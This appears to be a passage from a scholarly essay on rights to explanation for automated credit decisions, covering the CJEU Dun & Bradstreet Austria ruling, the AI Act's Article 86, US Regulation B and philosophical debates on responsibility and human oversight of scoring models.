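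The phone company refused CK the contract after Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, a credit agency could say that it makes no decisions, while the phone company could say that it doesn't know how the score works.

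### What the Court held

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The Court derived this from the right to contest a decision, because people can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

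A company does not meet its duty to explain by providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The complexity of its system does not excuse the company from this duty, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used (paragraph 61). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them. The press release is not binding, but a right to learn the procedure "actually applied" would mean little if she could not understand how the company used her data.

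Paragraph 62 matters most for sensitivity analysis. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. An individual curve or a counterfactual shows this. But the Court required neither, and it left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be adequate. Another company might satisfy the law in some other way.

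The Court also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone operator's refusal. If the company had never given her the profile it sent to the operator, she could obtain it under her general right of access to her data. If the company had produced two different results, it had to explain the difference, including how it arrived at the one that led to the refusal.

### Which curve fits paragraph 62

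The credit applicant from the earlier sections has an income of 30,000 and one missed payment. Her individual curve crosses the approval threshold at 50,000. If the lender gives her this curve, or just the sentence "with an income of 50,000 we would have approved you", she learns how much her income would have had to vary for a different result.

The partial dependence curve for the same model crosses the approval threshold at 45,000, but the lender would still refuse her at that income. Explaining her refusal with this curve would understate the income she needs by 5,000. An ALE curve would be no better, because its values average zero over the cases and so can't be compared with the approval threshold.

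Some courts had previously accepted averages. Górski cites an appeal court in Amsterdam that required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to the factors across all cases, and an Austrian court that took a similar view. He explains that such weights can mislead because income may carry half of the weight in general, while credit history decides a particular case. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had argued in the SCHUFA case that people should get both the general weights and the reasons for their own result. The 2025 judgment covers the result as well as the mechanism, so general weights alone are probably no longer enough.

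One individual curve is an incomplete explanation. A curve for income doesn't show that the lender also used missed payments, so it has to come with a list of the data used. Even a curve for every feature could leave out the variation that mattered, if an applicant would have got the loan only by changing two features together.

CK's case also shows that a curve can be useful even for a feature the person can't change. According to the Vienna court's expert, the personal data behind her score included her date of birth, her address and her sex. She can't change her age or sex, so a curve for either would not help her get a contract. But if the curve for sex showed that the company would have given a man with the same record a better score, she would have a reason to contest the decision. In this part of the judgment, the Court is concerned with contesting decisions, so a company that discloses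 curves only for features the person can change may leave out the ones she most needs.

### The expert's list

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. He or she wanted much more than a statement about variations:

- the personal data that the company had turned into factors in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
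- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value, such as a range of ages that all count the same

In the credit model, this would mean giving the applicant the formula, her two contributions (+3 for income and −1 for the missed payment) and the constant of −4. She could add these numbers and see that her total of −2 is below the zero she needed. With some algebra, she could also find the income she needed, 50,000. The formula contains everything in the curve, but the Court objects that most people can't extract that information.

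If the score adds up points, she could even draw all of her individual curves herself from the intervals and values. Each curve would be a staircase with a step at the edge of every interval. For a boosted model with hundreds of trees, the formula would be useless to nearly everyone, but the company could still compute the curve.

CK could use the expert's list to check whether the explanation was true, which she could not do with a curve from the company. For this check, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's. If the formula reproduced both her score and the others, she could be fairly confident that it was the one the company used.

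That check was important in this case because the company's account did not seem to match what it had done. An individual curve can be clear and still come from the wrong model, or from an old version of the right one, and the person who receives it has no way to tell.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for CK to verify it. The CJEU answered a slightly different question, explaining that her right to check whether her *personal data* are correct comes from the general right of access. It did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation must describe what the company actually did, but the judgment doesn't spell out how someone without access to the model could check that it does. The judgment does provide a way for a court or authority to examine information that the company wants to keep secret.

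### Trade secrets

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A country can't settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance, because the outcome depends on the case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must now give the information to the competent authority or court. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The GDPR's preamble already stated that secrecy should not be a reason to withhold all information.

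Publishing a curve instead of the model avoids the conflict only if people can't work out the model from the curve, which depends on how simple the model is and how much of the curve the company shows. Suppose the credit applicant knows that the lender uses the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum. On her curve, p is 0.12 at an income of 30,000 and 0.27 at 40,000. The corresponding values of z are about −2 and −1, so she can work out that each additional 1,000 of income adds about 0.1 to z. With one more curve, for missed payments, she could work out the rest of the model.

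The crossing point reveals much less than the whole curve. If the lender says only that an income of 50,000 would have been enough, the applicant can't work out the weight of income, because many combinations of weights give the same crossing point. This makes a short counterfactual attractive to a company with secrets to protect, and it may be one reason for a court to accept it. But without the whole curve, the applicant can't even check whether the score at her actual income matches the one the lender gave her.

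### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer (the organization that uses the AI system, such as a bank or an employer) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A software company that only develops the system doesn't owe the person this explanation.

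The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). The list includes credit assessment and uses in employment and education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads a high-risk system's score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. An individual curve shows how the applicant's score would have changed with one feature, but the officer may have refused the loan for another reason, or may routinely overrule scores near the threshold. To explain the system's role, the bank therefore also has to describe how its staff use the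 score, which can't be learned from analysing the model.

Under Article 86(3), the right also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already provides the same right. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the directive gives the consumer a right to an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Górski's reading is reasonable for consumer loans, but Article 86 can still apply to credit that the directive doesn't cover. The words "to the extent" also support an argument that Article 86 applies to any element of the explanation that the directive omits.

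AlgoSoc, a research programme, published an article arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR overshadows the right and it covers only high-risk systems. The date from which Article 86 applies may limit its impact further.

A consumer manual from the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave that date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the delay.

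The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which shows the amended Act, lists Article 86 in Chapter IX, under "Remedies", not in Chapter III. The amendments do not change the general application date, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. In the Council of the EU text, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

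The other reason is an exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already in use. For a high-risk system put on the market or into service before Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this means that a bank that introduced a credit model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design would never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The recital is mainly about providers being able to keep selling the same type of system without new certification, so a court might decide that the exemption was never meant to remove people's right to an explanation. But the article refers to "this Regulation" without singling out any part of it. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

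Much will also depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Banks retrain credit models on new data, which can move an applicant's approval threshold by thousands of euros even when the program, features and purpose stay the same. A bank could plausibly argue that the retrained model has the same design.

None of this weakens the GDPR right, because the amended Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For now, someone in CK's position should rely on the GDPR.

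### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons, which the lender gives either with the refusal or on request. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

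The official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore tell the applicant in the credit example that the reasons were her income and her missed payment, without mentioning that an income of 50,000 would have been enough. Such an explanation is closer to a list of importance scores than to a curve, and it has the weakness that Fernández-Loría and colleagues found in those scores. The applicant can't tell from it whether changing only her income or only the missed payment would have made a difference.

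To choose the principal reasons, the lender also needs a way to rank features for one applicant, which individual curves don't provide by themselves. In the credit model, raising income to 50,000 reverses the decision and removing the missed payment doesn't, but that comparison depends on how large a change in income the lender considers.

A federal agency can withdraw its guidance on applying these rules to complex models, but the Act and the regulation would still require specific reasons.

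| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
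| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The principal reasons |

### Justifying a decision or explaining a model

Górski, writing in August 2026, thinks companies and researchers are concentrating on the wrong kind of explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. He argues that technical methods such as SHAP belong to the context of discovery because they describe how a model got from inputs to output, while a refused applicant needs a reason she can examine and dispute.

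His main analogy is with judges. A judgment gives the parties the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. Nobody expects it to describe which neurons fired in the judge's brain or what mood the judge was in. Judges also rely on experts, but in Polish law an expert's opinion doesn't bind the court, and the court can't justify its decision merely by saying that an expert had decided the matter. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from a credit agency should not be able to justify its decision merely by saying that the score was too low.

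A proper justification, on this view, sets out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and shows how the decision follows from them. Górski draws on European guidelines under which a company should say which categories of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision. For credit, people can argue about whether a decision meets the standard in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only as far as that is necessary and proportionate.

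An individual curve can't meet that standard. Suppose a lender's curves show that an applicant would have got the loan at an address two streets away. The curves establish that the model responds to her address, but the lender still has to argue that an address is relevant information about her finances, which is a legal question.

Górski is less convincing when he says that technical explanations don't give people knowledge they can act on. The user research he describes mostly involved showing lawyers the outputs of LIME, SHAP and similar methods, such as passages of text with the most influential fragments marked, which the lawyers didn't know how to interpret. But his own survey of technical methods includes counterfactuals and "actionable recourse", which tells a person what to do to reverse the result. An applicant who learns that cancelling her credit cards would have been enough knows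 what she can do. His objection holds for formulas and tables of weights, which the Court of Justice also considers inadequate.

The analogy with a judge is also imperfect. An appeal court can overturn a judgment because the judge's stated reasons are bad, whatever the judge was actually thinking. A lender's model, however, produces the same scores whether the stated reasons are good or bad. Someone can write a persuasive justification afterwards that has nothing to do with why the model refused the applicant.

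Contesting a decision therefore requires both a technical explanation and a legal justification. Górski asks for both in his abstract, despite the title of his paper. The Court's wording also supports this, since a company must explain what it "actually applied" and the person must be able to contest the result. CK had received an account that was easy enough to follow, in which the company gave her data equal weight and rated her favourably, but it did not show how this led to her refusal.

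Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was too low for the repayments, which is a relevant and lawful reason. If her individual curve for income is flat from 10,000 to 100,000, and the curve for her address crosses the threshold, then raising her income alone would not have helped, and the bank's stated reason doesn't match what its model did. She could not have learned this from the bank's justification. To show that the bank was wrong to use her address, she would need the bank's reasons and the law as well as the curves.

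## Who is responsible for a decision made with an algorithm

A bank could answer a refused applicant by telling her that the model made the decision. The usual objection is that people can delegate a task to an algorithm but not the responsibility for it. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give a short version of the argument. Spelled out, it has four steps:

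1. Only an agent can be responsible for a decision, meaning someone who acts voluntarily and consciously and can answer for what she does.
2. An algorithm is not an agent in this sense.
3. An algorithm therefore can't be responsible for a decision.
4. A person who leaves a decision to an algorithm remains responsible for it.

Steps 1 to 3 show only that the algorithm isn't responsible. They don't rule out that nobody is. Step 4 needs another premise, that someone who has the power to decide and chooses to use an algorithm is responsible for the result. This is plausible in ordinary cases. A landlord who picks tenants by rolling dice is responsible for picking them that way, even though he doesn't control how the dice fall.

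Step 2 depends on what counts as an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) accepts that AI systems can act and decide in some sense, but explicitly assumes that they lack the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires. This assumption is easy to accept for a credit model, which is a fixed function from an applicant's features to a score.

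### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A hailstorm can be responsible for a ruined crop, but only in the causal sense that the crop would have survived without it. A credit model can be responsible for a refusal in the same way. Moral responsibility means that someone deserves praise or blame and owes other people an explanation. Legal responsibility means that the law gives someone a duty, such as paying compensation, sometimes even if they did nothing wrong.

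The argument is about moral responsibility. The model can still be a cause of the refusal, and a legislature could still make an AI system a legal person. Companies are already legal persons, although Coeckelbergh thinks their responsibility can always be traced back to human beings. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports that proposals to give AI systems legal personhood have met much opposition. One objection is that punishing a system is pointless if it can't suffer.

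In the credit example, the model gives the applicant a score of 0.12, which causes the refusal. A manager at the bank chose the features and set the approval threshold at 0.5, so the manager is morally responsible for those choices. If the applicant sues, she will probably sue the bank.

### What a person has to know

Coeckelbergh takes two conditions for responsibility from Aristotle. The person must have enough control over the action and must know what she is doing. Aristotle lists several things a person can be ignorant of, including whom she is acting on, her aim and the instrument she is using. Later philosophers add awareness of the consequences, of the alternatives and of the action's moral significance.

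A sensitivity curve provides part of this knowledge. It shows a loan officer how the model's prediction depends on a feature such as income, and which incomes would have led to approval. It doesn't show how a refusal will affect the applicant. It can also give the officer false confidence in the model if it is an average that hides opposite effects, or if it relies on predictions far from the data.

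Suppose the curve for age rises from 0.4 at age 25 to 0.6 at age 60. The officer learns that the model would refuse this applicant at 25 and approve her at 60 with an otherwise identical record. The curve doesn't show whether age ought to count. Data on past loans might show that older borrowers repay more often, but that would mean only that age helps the model predict. Whether it is fair to refuse a young person because other young people defaulted is a moral and legal question.

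Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, bases a general objection on this point. An explanation is useful for checking a decision only if the reader already knows which considerations are acceptable. If an explanation cites an applicant's height, a loan officer can reject the result because she knows that height is irrelevant. But Robbins argues that people who already know the acceptable considerations can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

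The first half of this argument is right, but the second half is too strong. A bank can be sure that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight to give each. In the credit model, one missed payment offsets 10,000 of income, and a learning algorithm can estimate a number like this from past loans better than a committee could guess it. The bank can also know that height and race are unacceptable without a complete list of what is acceptable. The argument is stronger against a model with hundreds of features that nobody has examined one by one.

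Robbins accepts that an explanation can also suggest new considerations. If a diagnostic model relied on a particular eye colour, doctors wouldn't know whether that was a good reason for the diagnosis. They could test whether the colour is associated with the disease. Until they did, the explanation would give them a hypothesis but wouldn't justify the diagnosis.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn and act autonomously can leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. As Lima and colleagues summarize the argument, if a machine keeps adapting to new situations, its manufacturer can't fully predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it. Neither then has the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. The machine can't suitably be held responsible either, which leaves a responsibility gap.

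The gap directly challenges step 4 of the argument above. Some philosophers reply that an algorithm, however complicated, is a tool whose behaviour results from the decisions of the people who design and use it. On this view, a gap can arise only if people choose to build systems they can't understand or control, and they are responsible for that choice. This reply works well for the decision to use such a machine, but less well for a particular harm that nobody could have foreseen, because being to blame for taking a risk is different from being to blame for everything that follows.

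Another proposal is that someone should accept responsibility in advance. In a debate about automated warfare, Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a person of sufficiently high standing could do this, and some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents their cars cause. Such a promise gives victims someone to seek compensation from. But it doesn't give whoever makes it any more control over the machine, so it justifies compensation more convincingly than blame.

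Other writers propose treating the machine itself as responsible in a limited sense, or dividing responsibility between people and machines. The objections to step 2 apply to these proposals, because a machine can't understand blame or respond to it.

The responsibility gap is narrower for credit models than for the machines Matthias described, because a finished credit model doesn't keep adapting and the bank can test it before using it. If an applicant's score depends heavily on her address, the bank could have discovered this with a few thousand predictions. A bank that never checked can't excuse itself by calling the model a black box, since its ignorance was avoidable. Some ignorance remains even after a careful check, because nobody can examine every combination of twenty features.

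Responsibility is harder to assign when machines act too fast for anyone to intervene. Coeckelbergh gives the examples of high-frequency trading and automated missile defence, and asks whether people should build such systems at all.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people are involved, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, those who might have been responsible included the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car and the state that allowed the tests. Even if they share the responsibility, it is still unclear how much each of them has. Coeckelbergh adds that some of them may want to misrepresent what they did, so investigators need records of who did what and when.

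Bellenguez and colleagues describe how even two people can each leave responsibility to the other. An analyst designs a program that plans delivery routes, and a transport manager uses it. The manager asked for short routes, so the analyst made the program minimize distance. Managers who planned routes by hand couldn't find the shortest one, which left drivers some slack to rest or adapt, but the program removes that slack. The analyst works with general rules and doesn't know the drivers. The manager does know them but didn't choose the rules, so each may think the drivers' exhaustion is the other's concern.

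A curve could help here if the analyst and the manager looked at it together. If it showed that the program's chosen route hardly changes however tired the driver is, they would have to discuss whether it should. But if the program has no input for tiredness, the analyst can't draw this curve, and only the manager or the drivers can point out that the input is missing.

### Who is owed an explanation

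The first reason to explain a model is that its user must know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh gives a second reason, which he considers at least as important. He sees responsibility as a relation between the person who acts and the people she affects, who can reasonably ask her why she acted as she did. He calls this answerability. A banker who can't explain why the system recommended a refusal doesn't know what she is doing and can't answer the applicant either.

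On this view the banker owes the applicant an explanation, and the technical analysis is meant to help her give it. She has to select what the applicant wants and needs to know, so developers should ask the people affected what kind of explanation would help them. The banker doesn't have to describe every cause of the score. People don't do that when they explain their own decisions, and Coeckelbergh thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else.

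Robbins agrees that a refused loan calls for an explanation but objects to a general principle that AI must be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it can do, not on who or what made it. If his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation, but if she starts to dance, "I don't know" is a good enough answer. The first case doesn't mean that children must be able to explain everything they do. Similarly, a program that labels a mole as suspicious may need no explanation if the only consequence is a biopsy and the program is more accurate than dermatologists.

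Robbins concludes that the result needs explaining, not the process. This is a good rule for deciding when to demand an explanation, but it doesn't mean the explanation can ignore the process. He also wants to know which considerations contributed to the result. In one of his examples, an algorithm correctly labels a man as dangerous, but does so because of his race. That reason is unacceptable, and nobody could discover it from the result alone.

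Robbins also thinks that the explanation should go to the person who uses the system rather than the person affected. An applicant who learns that the model counted her debt-to-income ratio can't judge whether the ratio was high enough to matter, but a loan officer can. This argument holds if the explanation is meant to let someone overrule the model. Robbins accepts that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as finding out what they could change. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the officer needs an explanation to control the decision and the applicant needs one to hold the officer to account. The officer may want curves for every feature, marked to show where the data are thin, while the applicant may want only the crossing point that matters to her.

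Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, are more sceptical about explanations for the people affected. They find four purposes of giving reasons in law:

- to make the decision better and more just
- to allow people to challenge it
- to respect the people on both sides as autonomous human beings
- to strengthen the authority of whoever decides

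Giving reasons serves the first purpose by putting pressure on the decision-maker. A judge who knows she must write down her reasons thinks more slowly and avoids decisions she can't defend. This pressure has no effect on a model, and a program that explains the model's scores afterwards doesn't change them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations largely fail at the first three purposes but achieve the fourth, because they make decisions easier to accept. They consider this dangerous, since a persuasive explanation can make people accept a bad decision.

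They are right about the model but underestimate the pressure on the people who build it. A bank that had to show every applicant how its prediction for her varies with her address might stop using addresses. They are also too pessimistic about challenges to a decision. The Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on such challenges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the earlier example of the applicant's address showed how a curve can help with one.

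### When an explanation shifts the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations produced by a separate method after a decision can make it harder to hold the right people to account. Such explanations include individual curves and counterfactuals.

People often assign blame based on someone's reasons for acting. If a system appears to give reasons, they may treat it as an agent with intentions and blame it instead of the company that built it. Explanations can also make the people affected by a decision seem to have control over it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and tells her that an income of 50,000 would have been enough. If she still earns 30,000 a year later, a second refusal may look like her own failure, although she had no say in the features, the threshold or her wages. Lima and colleagues warn that companies could encourage both impressions to escape responsibility.

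Lima and colleagues suggest that adding an explanation may lead people to blame an algorithm more, but the evidence is indirect. In the experiments they cite, people blamed algorithms that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but those experiments did not test the effect of explanations. The effect probably also depends on the wording. "The system considered your income too low" makes the model sound like a person making a judgment. "We refuse applicants whose score is below 0.5, and yours was 0.12" gives the same result but makes it clear that the bank set the rule.

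Their recommendations include using models that people can understand directly, where possible, and deciding before development begins whether the task needs explanations. They also want binding regulation, because a company could offer explanations voluntarily to make stricter rules seem unnecessary.

### Which curve should a regulator demand?

A regulator that supervises lenders has the same problem as an applicant, but on a larger scale, because it can't fully understand a model with hundreds of features and has to settle for a summary. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines which summary the regulator should choose.

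In their model, the lender wants predictions with the smallest mean squared error. The regulator wants somewhat different predictions, for example because it worries more about a recession. It can see only a projection of the lender's model, the result of regressing the predictions on a few chosen features, and it can order the lender to give this projection particular values. The lender obeys but otherwise chooses the predictions it prefers.

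Their example has two features. Let x1 be 1 for applicants who have defaulted before and 0 for the rest, and let x2 be 1 for applicants who have a home-equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against their house. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, a share q have a credit line, and the two features are independent. Any model of these features has the form

f = θ0 + (x1 − ½)θ1 + (x2 − q)θ2 + (x1 − ½)(x2 − q)θ12

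The projection onto x1, which is the partial dependence curve for past default, shows θ0 and θ1, because the other two terms average to zero at each value of x1. The projection onto x2 shows θ0 and θ2. Neither projection shows the interaction, θ12.

The lender and the regulator disagree about the credit line. In good times it is a sign that an applicant will repay, but in a recession it is a sign that she won't. Suppose 30 percent of applicants have one, the probability of a recession is 20 percent, and the chances of repayment are as follows:

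| Past default | Credit line | Good times | Recession | Lender's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No | Yes | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Yes | No | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The lender predicts the average over good and bad times, while the regulator wants it to use the recession column.

If the regulator demands the curve for past default, it sees average predictions of 0.86 for people without a default and 0.66 for people with one. The recession averages are 0.79 and 0.59, so the regulator orders the lender to match them. The lender lowers every prediction by about 0.07. The curve is now what the regulator asked for, but the model still gives people with a credit line a higher score than people without one.

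If the regulator instead demands the curve for the credit line, it sees average predictions of 0.75 without a credit line and 0.79 with one, and orders the lender to change the 0.79 to 0.55. The lender lowers the predictions for people with a credit line by 0.24, and all four predictions then match the recession column.

The regulator could also ban complex models and allow the lender to use only one feature. The table compares the results by the typical (root mean square) difference from the predictions the regulator wants:

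| Rule | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.13 |
| Both features allowed, regulator sets the curve for past default | 0.11 |
| Both features allowed, regulator sets the curve for the credit line | 0 |
| Only past default allowed | 0.09 |
| Only the credit line allowed | 0.10 |

Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should choose the features that best explain the difference between the predictions the lender wants and those the regulator wants. In the example, this difference depends only on the credit line, which accounts for 3 percent of the variance of the lender's original predictions. Past default accounts for the other 97 percent, so an analyst who wanted the most informative curve would have wrongly picked the one for past default.

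They also prove that a complex model with a required projection is better for the regulator than a simple model it can see completely whenever the chosen features explain the disagreement more accurately than the simple model's features explain the regulator's own preferred predictions. This condition holds with the curve for the credit line but fails with the curve for past default, where the ban does better (0.09 against 0.11).

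Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, using a boosted tree model with 518 variables. An unregulated lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than applicants from an ethnic or racial minority. The difference fell to 0.9 points when the required projection used the features that best summarized the model, and almost to zero when it used the features most closely related to group membership. Restricting the lender to a simple model reduced the difference by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably less accurate.

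The result depends on generous assumptions. In the formal model, the regulator knows the distribution of the data as well as the lender does and knows exactly how their aims differ. A real regulator may not suspect that the credit line is a problem until a recession. If the regulator and lender disagreed about how past default and the credit line interact, neither curve would show it. The regulator also has to decide what the predictions should be before it can choose a curve, so it remains responsible for that judgment, as the lender is for its model.

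### Does the person in charge really decide?

Many organizations say that a model only advises and that a person makes the decision. That person is then responsible under the non-delegation argument. But if she approves whatever the model recommends, she has little more control over the decision than an applicant does, and her signature is weak evidence that she made it.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's score influences expert decisions. They used 19,545 real applications to a selective American university from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two boosted tree models to predict admission from past decisions, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

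For each applicant, the admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two models, chosen at random. They did not know which model it came from. Deliberately showing a bad score would have been unethical, but both scores were equally defensible. If the officers had followed the scores, applicants would have done better when the officers saw the higher of their two scores.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the decisions hardly depended on which score the officers saw.

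That conclusion is a little too strong. The university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to just over one percentage point, so the data can't rule out that a higher score increased admissions by a quarter. However, if the officers relied heavily on the score, one would expect its effect to rise steadily with the size of the disagreement, and it didn't. When the first model's score was three points higher, officers admitted 5.3 percent of applicants with the higher score and 1.6 percent with the lower one. (The paper prints this difference with a minus sign, but its admission rates show it is positive.) When the second model's score was five points higher, they admitted none with the higher score and 4.7 percent with the lower one.

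The result could mean that the officers largely ignored the scores, or that they used them but treated differences of a point or two as noise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the officers made the decisions and are responsible for them. But the result doesn't show that they were correcting the model's mistakes, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

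Conditions at the university also favoured independent judgment. The officers were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters that the models had not fully used, and no score led to automatic rejection. A loan officer whose screen shows a score and an approval threshold works under different conditions. The lay people in the loan experiment described earlier abandoned more of their own correct answers when bad advice came with an explanation.

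In other field studies that Lee and colleagues review, people exercised real control over decisions made with an algorithm, sometimes with fairer results and sometimes with less fair ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated was 20 percent under the algorithm alone, and child-welfare workers reduced it to 9 percent. In Kentucky, a reform gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score, and they departed from it towards harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

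Control may also weaken with time. Bellenguez and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that people who see every case through a program gradually lose the ability to notice what it leaves out, and that newcomers never acquire that ability. The admissions experiment covered only one cycle, so it can't show whether officers rely more on scores after ten years.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The EU has postponed this duty for credit assessment until December 2027.

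Individual curves could help a bank meet the part about interpreting the output. If an officer sees that the score changes sharply at an income just above the applicant's, she has a reason to check the figure before refusing the loan. But the curve doesn't give her time to check it or the authority to approve the loan anyway. If the bank expects her to process an application every three minutes and reprimands her for departing from the score, she can't realistically use the override button. Lima and colleagues point out that the person closest to a harmful decision may take blame that belongs to others. Here, most of the blame belongs to the managers who set her targets.
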